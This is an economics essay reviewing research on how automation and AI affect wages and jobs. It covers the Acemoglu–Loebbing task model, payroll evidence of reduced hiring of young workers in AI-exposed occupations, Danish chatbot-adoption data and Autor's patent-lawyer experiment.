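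Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for all the remaining tasks. Average pay always rises in the model, partly because Acemoglu and Loebbing assume that firms can buy any amount of capital at the same price. But when machines do only a few tasks, the gain is small, and real pay falls for the workers closest to those tasks.

The pattern changes if automation spreads to all the simple tasks. Further progress then pushes everyone towards more complex work and widens pay gaps along the whole scale, with the least skilled doing worst. A shortage of low-skill workers can make this happen sooner, because it raises their pay and gives employers more reason to automate their work.

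That might help explain why low-paid occupations lost share after 2016 while their pay rose, a combination the 2013 model cannot produce. But in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, when scarce low-skill labour causes a shift of this kind, pay at the very bottom falls relative to pay a little higher up, whereas in the United States pay at the bottom rose relative to pay in the middle.

### Fitting the model to American wages

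Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted the model to the US wage distribution of 1980 and to Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how automation changed wages between 1980 and 2016. They reduced the cost of capital in the model by 79 per cent, matching the fall in the real cost of equipment and software over those years.

| Effect of automation on the log wage gap, 1980–2016 | Estimate from data | Model |
|---|---|---|
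| Between the 30th and 10th percentiles | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Between the median and the 30th percentile | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Between the 90th percentile and the median | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The close fit is weak evidence for the theory, because Acemoglu and Loebbing chose six parameters to match seven figures, including these three. The estimates also show very little polarisation in the lower half. The 30th percentile, where automation did the most harm, lost only 2 log points relative to the 10th. Mainly, the top pulled away from everyone else.

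They then used the model to simulate changes that have not happened. A second fall of 79 per cent in the cost of capital polarises wages again, but automation reaches further down the scale and inequality grows more than it did after the first fall.

To represent AI, they made capital more productive at the tasks people still do, at both ends of the scale, and left its peak productivity unchanged. They sized the change so that total output net of capital spending grows as much as it does with the second fall in capital's cost. Jobs and wages still polarise, but low-paid workers do worse than in the previous simulation and the highest-paid gain more. Cheaper capital makes existing machines more productive, which helps everyone, whereas this version of AI mostly takes over new tasks.

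This result depends heavily on AI becoming better at simple work. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's illustration of the scale, the simplest tasks are manual, and a language model cannot lift a patient or clean a room. The simulation also bases capital's productivity across tasks on the machines of 1980 to 2016, which were comparatively poor at complex tasks. If AI is better at analysis than at cleaning, the simulation is wrong about which tasks it will automate first. In an interview with the LMU Faculty of Economics, *Automation and Polarization* (2026), Loebbing called this part of the paper more speculative than the rest.

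The last simulation raises the minimum wage from $10.35, the average across US states in 2022, to about $16. Pay rises by up to 10 per cent at the bottom and falls by up to 5 per cent at the top. Employment falls by about 10 per cent, all of it among the least skilled, and firms automate the simplest tasks. The job losses are this large partly because the model assumes competitive labour markets, in which no employer can pay workers less than they produce. Autor, Dube and McGrew's evidence on job changes suggests that many low-wage employers could do this, in which case a higher minimum can raise pay with fewer job losses.

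### How machine learning gets round Polanyi's paradox

With machine learning, nobody has to state the rule. To make a program that recognises cups, an engineer collects thousands of pictures and labels each one "cup" or "not cup". A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the program, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The finished program follows a rule that people usually cannot put into words.

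Language models learn similarly, by predicting what comes next in text. Developers then train them further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. These methods suit work that leaves many written examples or whose results are easy to check. Programming has both advantages, since programmers have published a great deal of code and can run a program to see whether it works.

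Taxi driving scored among the least routine occupations on Autor and Dorn's index, but driverless taxis now carry large numbers of paying passengers in several American cities.

The other is computer systems analysis. AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in one standard set of software tasks in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024, and they now write much of the software at leading technology companies. Economists use them too. Meng and Chen (2026) used the AI coding tools Claude Code and Codex to draft text, write the analysis code and search the literature for *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

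The index was a reasonable guide to what conventional programs could do, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do. It still ranks cleaning and taxi driving close together, although driverless taxis now operate on city streets. Economists therefore use newer measures of exposure, which rate how much a language model could speed up each task or count the tasks people ask one to do. The new measures overlap with the index, and bank tellers, file clerks and bookkeepers rank high on both.

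### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent overall. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

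Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap came from reduced hiring, since young workers were not leaving or losing exposed jobs more often than before.

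Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on people's requests to the model Claude to distinguish two uses of AI. In some requests the model does the task itself, and in others it helps a person do it. The table shows the percentage change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each use. Figures in brackets are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Age | AI does the task | AI helps a person |
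|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | (+1.6) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | (+1.0) |
| 31–34 | (−1.7) | (+1.4) |
| 35–40 | (−1.4) | (+0.4) |
| 41–49 | (−0.8) | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | (−0.6) | (+1.5) |

The difference by age may arise because Polanyi's paradox still partly holds. AI may replace knowledge that people have written down and taught in courses, but experienced workers have also learned things on the job that nobody recorded. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on taught knowledge, and older people's grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge learned on the job. But the pattern for young people is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

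Controlling for education also weakens the main result. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the most exposed group lost about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed, but only 9 after the same control. It is hard to know which figure is better, because the control removes the effect of unrelated problems in the market for graduates, but also part of any effect AI has by replacing what graduates learn.

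Exposed occupations did well relative to others early in the pandemic, but were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They have since fallen well below it, so a return to normal does not fully explain the decline.

The gap is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points at ADP's clients and about 2 points in the American Community Survey, where it was not statistically significant. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and have more exposed jobs.

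### Is the pattern specific to AI?

Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in public data. They compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. They found a relative loss of about 18 log points for late 2025. A similar comparison of occupations, using survey data to September 2026, showed a loss of about 13 log points, but this shrank to 2 and was no longer statistically significant when they weighted small groups of workers the same as large ones.

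They then applied the industry comparison to the years around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and found relative losses of about 17 and 19 log points. Generative AI did not exist then, so other causes can produce a gap this large. But exposed industries also lost older workers in those periods, whereas this time their employment of older workers rose slightly, although the estimate is imprecise. There has been no comparable recession since 2022 either. The comparison makes AI a less certain cause but does not rule it out.

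Studies that observe whether employers use AI disagree. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no such difference in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, and linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay up to December 2024.

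In Denmark, too, fewer young people were working in occupations exposed to AI, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots. Workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

The Danish study measures AI adoption better than the American one, which used job advertisements listing AI skills as a proxy. But the Danish study probably misses some effects. About 40 per cent of workers used chatbots even where their employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison group included many AI users. If employers in general hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, comparing employers would not show the drop. The records also end before AI agents, which can complete long tasks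 on their own, came into wide use.

### How much the "no effect" results rule out

Most studies of the whole workforce find no effect of AI on employment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an analysis published on 14 October by the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment. But any effect may still be too small to detect. A second paper by Meng and Chen, *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), notes that American workers spent only 4 to 6 per cent of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving about 2 per cent of their hours.

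On those figures, each hour spent with AI saves about 0.36 hours. If employers cut jobs to match all the time saved, employment would fall by roughly 0.36 per cent for each 1 per cent of working time spent with AI. When Meng and Chen repeated the Budget Lab's comparison, they could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39 per cent. Firms could therefore have cut jobs in full proportion to the time saved without the comparison showing a clear effect.

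It is also compatible with the large gap among young workers in the payroll data. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A gap of 21 points between those groups and the rest is therefore about 1 per cent of all jobs, which is less than the share of working time that workers say they save. Employers could have produced the whole gap by using some of the saved time to leave entry-level jobs unfilled.

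### The middle, the bottom or professionals

The payroll results do not support the prediction that AI hurts the lowest-paid most. Young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI, which include most manual work. There is little sign yet that experienced professionals are losing their jobs. The losses are among people starting out in professional and clerical office work.

Part of this looks like a continuation of the earlier loss of middle-skill jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, the jobs most exposed to AI shrank while the least exposed grew, and the gap extended to workers up to about age 30. In occupations where more than 70 per cent have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with less difference between more and less exposed jobs, which makes that decline harder to attribute to AI. The earlier decline in routine work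 happened largely because fewer young people entered it.

Evidence on pay is less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay by age or exposure, but their data exclude bonuses and shares, which are largest in highly paid exposed jobs. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports notable earnings gains in more exposed occupations. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that pay rose about 2 per cent over three years in occupations whose exposure grew, and attributes this to changes in who held the jobs rather than to raises for individual workers. Average pay rises when firms stop hiring juniors, even if no worker's pay changes, and this may have happened among clerks after 1980.

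*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, is the main evidence for wage losses among low-paid workers. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023 in those that used AI most. The estimated fall was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant effect on top earners or on employment. The figure for service workers is hard to believe because few of them do work a chatbot can help with, so it probably rests on a handful of occupations. Low-paid workers' wage growth was also slowing in these years as the labour market weakened.

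### Autor's experiment with patent lawyers

Autor's 2026 work on AI concerns professionals. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, describes an experiment with 133 lawyers at 11 American patent law firms. The researchers gave a random two thirds of them an AI tool for drafting patents. After 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted patents from simulated material, and patent attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used the tool.

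After 90 days, access to the tool had raised drafting scores by 0.38 standard deviations, and both junior and senior lawyers had improved. The researchers then took the tool away and tested the lawyers' own judgement. Those with at least seven years in practice had improved on average, but the juniors had not. Autor called AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already understood the work learned from using it.

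Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than any of the employment studies, but it addresses a much narrower question and did not measure hiring or pay. Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employed Autor's six co-authors, and the law firms all draft patents for Google. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, cautions more generally that such experiments give everyone the same tasks, so they reveal little about inequality between occupations, or between juniors and seniors who normally do different work.

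The experiment suggests that AI will help established professionals and make it harder for newcomers to get started, and the payroll data show the same pattern by age. If firms hire fewer juniors, and those they hire learn less, there will eventually be fewer experienced people for AI to assist. Autor does not expect large net job losses. He worries that AI will eliminate some specialties while creating others, and that most of the people who lose the old careers will not get the new ones.
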